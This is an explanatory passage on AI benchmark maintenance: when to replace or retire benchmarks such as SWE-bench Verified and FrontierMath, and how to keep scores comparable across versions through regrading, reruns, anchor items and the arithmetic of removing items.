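Replacing a benchmark makes more sense than repairing it when its items have leaked, when repair would mean rewriting most of them, or when models have solved the task but a harder version still matters. Correcting SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have removed its solutions from the models' training data. The replacement needs its own audit before anyone switches, and the audit should cover items that models pass as well as ones they fail. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months because a check for leakage can't reveal broken tests. For a claim about a fast-changing skill, a benchmark that keeps adding new items may be worth its extra cost.

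Evaluators should stop using a benchmark to compare leading models when the remaining differences in scores come from noise, faults in the test or memorization, and nobody can fix this with reasonable effort. A sound test that leading models have solved is still useful for comparing smaller models or checking whether an update has made a model worse. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test was valid, and advise makers to set the conditions for revision or retirement when they design a benchmark. Setting them early also makes it harder for a developer to drop a test just because its own model does badly.

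If the test is merely too small, it doesn't need to be repaired, replaced or retired. Averaging repeated answers and comparing models item by item may be enough. If not, the makers can add items.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Scores on a repaired benchmark need a version number, as do scores on a generated one. Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available, which lets others check old results.

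If only the answer key changed, the makers can regrade the models' stored answers. If the questions or the testing software changed, they have to rerun some models on both versions. These should include both weak and strong models, because the change may affect them differently. In the FrontierMath example above, correcting the key raises the strong model's score by 36 points and the weak one's by eight, so adding a constant to old scores would give the wrong result. Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and removed the older results from the default graph.

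Unchanged items can also serve as anchors for comparing versions of a benchmark. FrontierMath has 203 of them, but a model's score on those alone shouldn't replace its score on the full benchmark, because the unchanged problems may be easier or harder than the others.

When the makers only remove items, simple arithmetic limits the effect. If they remove a share d, then

score on the kept items − old score = d × (score on the kept items − score on the removed items).

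Removing items from a benchmark can change a model's score by at most the share of items removed. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, so a score can change by at most 3.2 points. GPT-5 Mini's score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The FrontierMath repair removed 12 of 350 problems, which could change a score by at most 3.4 points, so any larger rise must come from corrections to the remaining problems or from a change in how the models were run. A graph that covers both versions of FrontierMath should show a break at June 2026 so that readers don't mistake the repair for a sudden improvement in the models.
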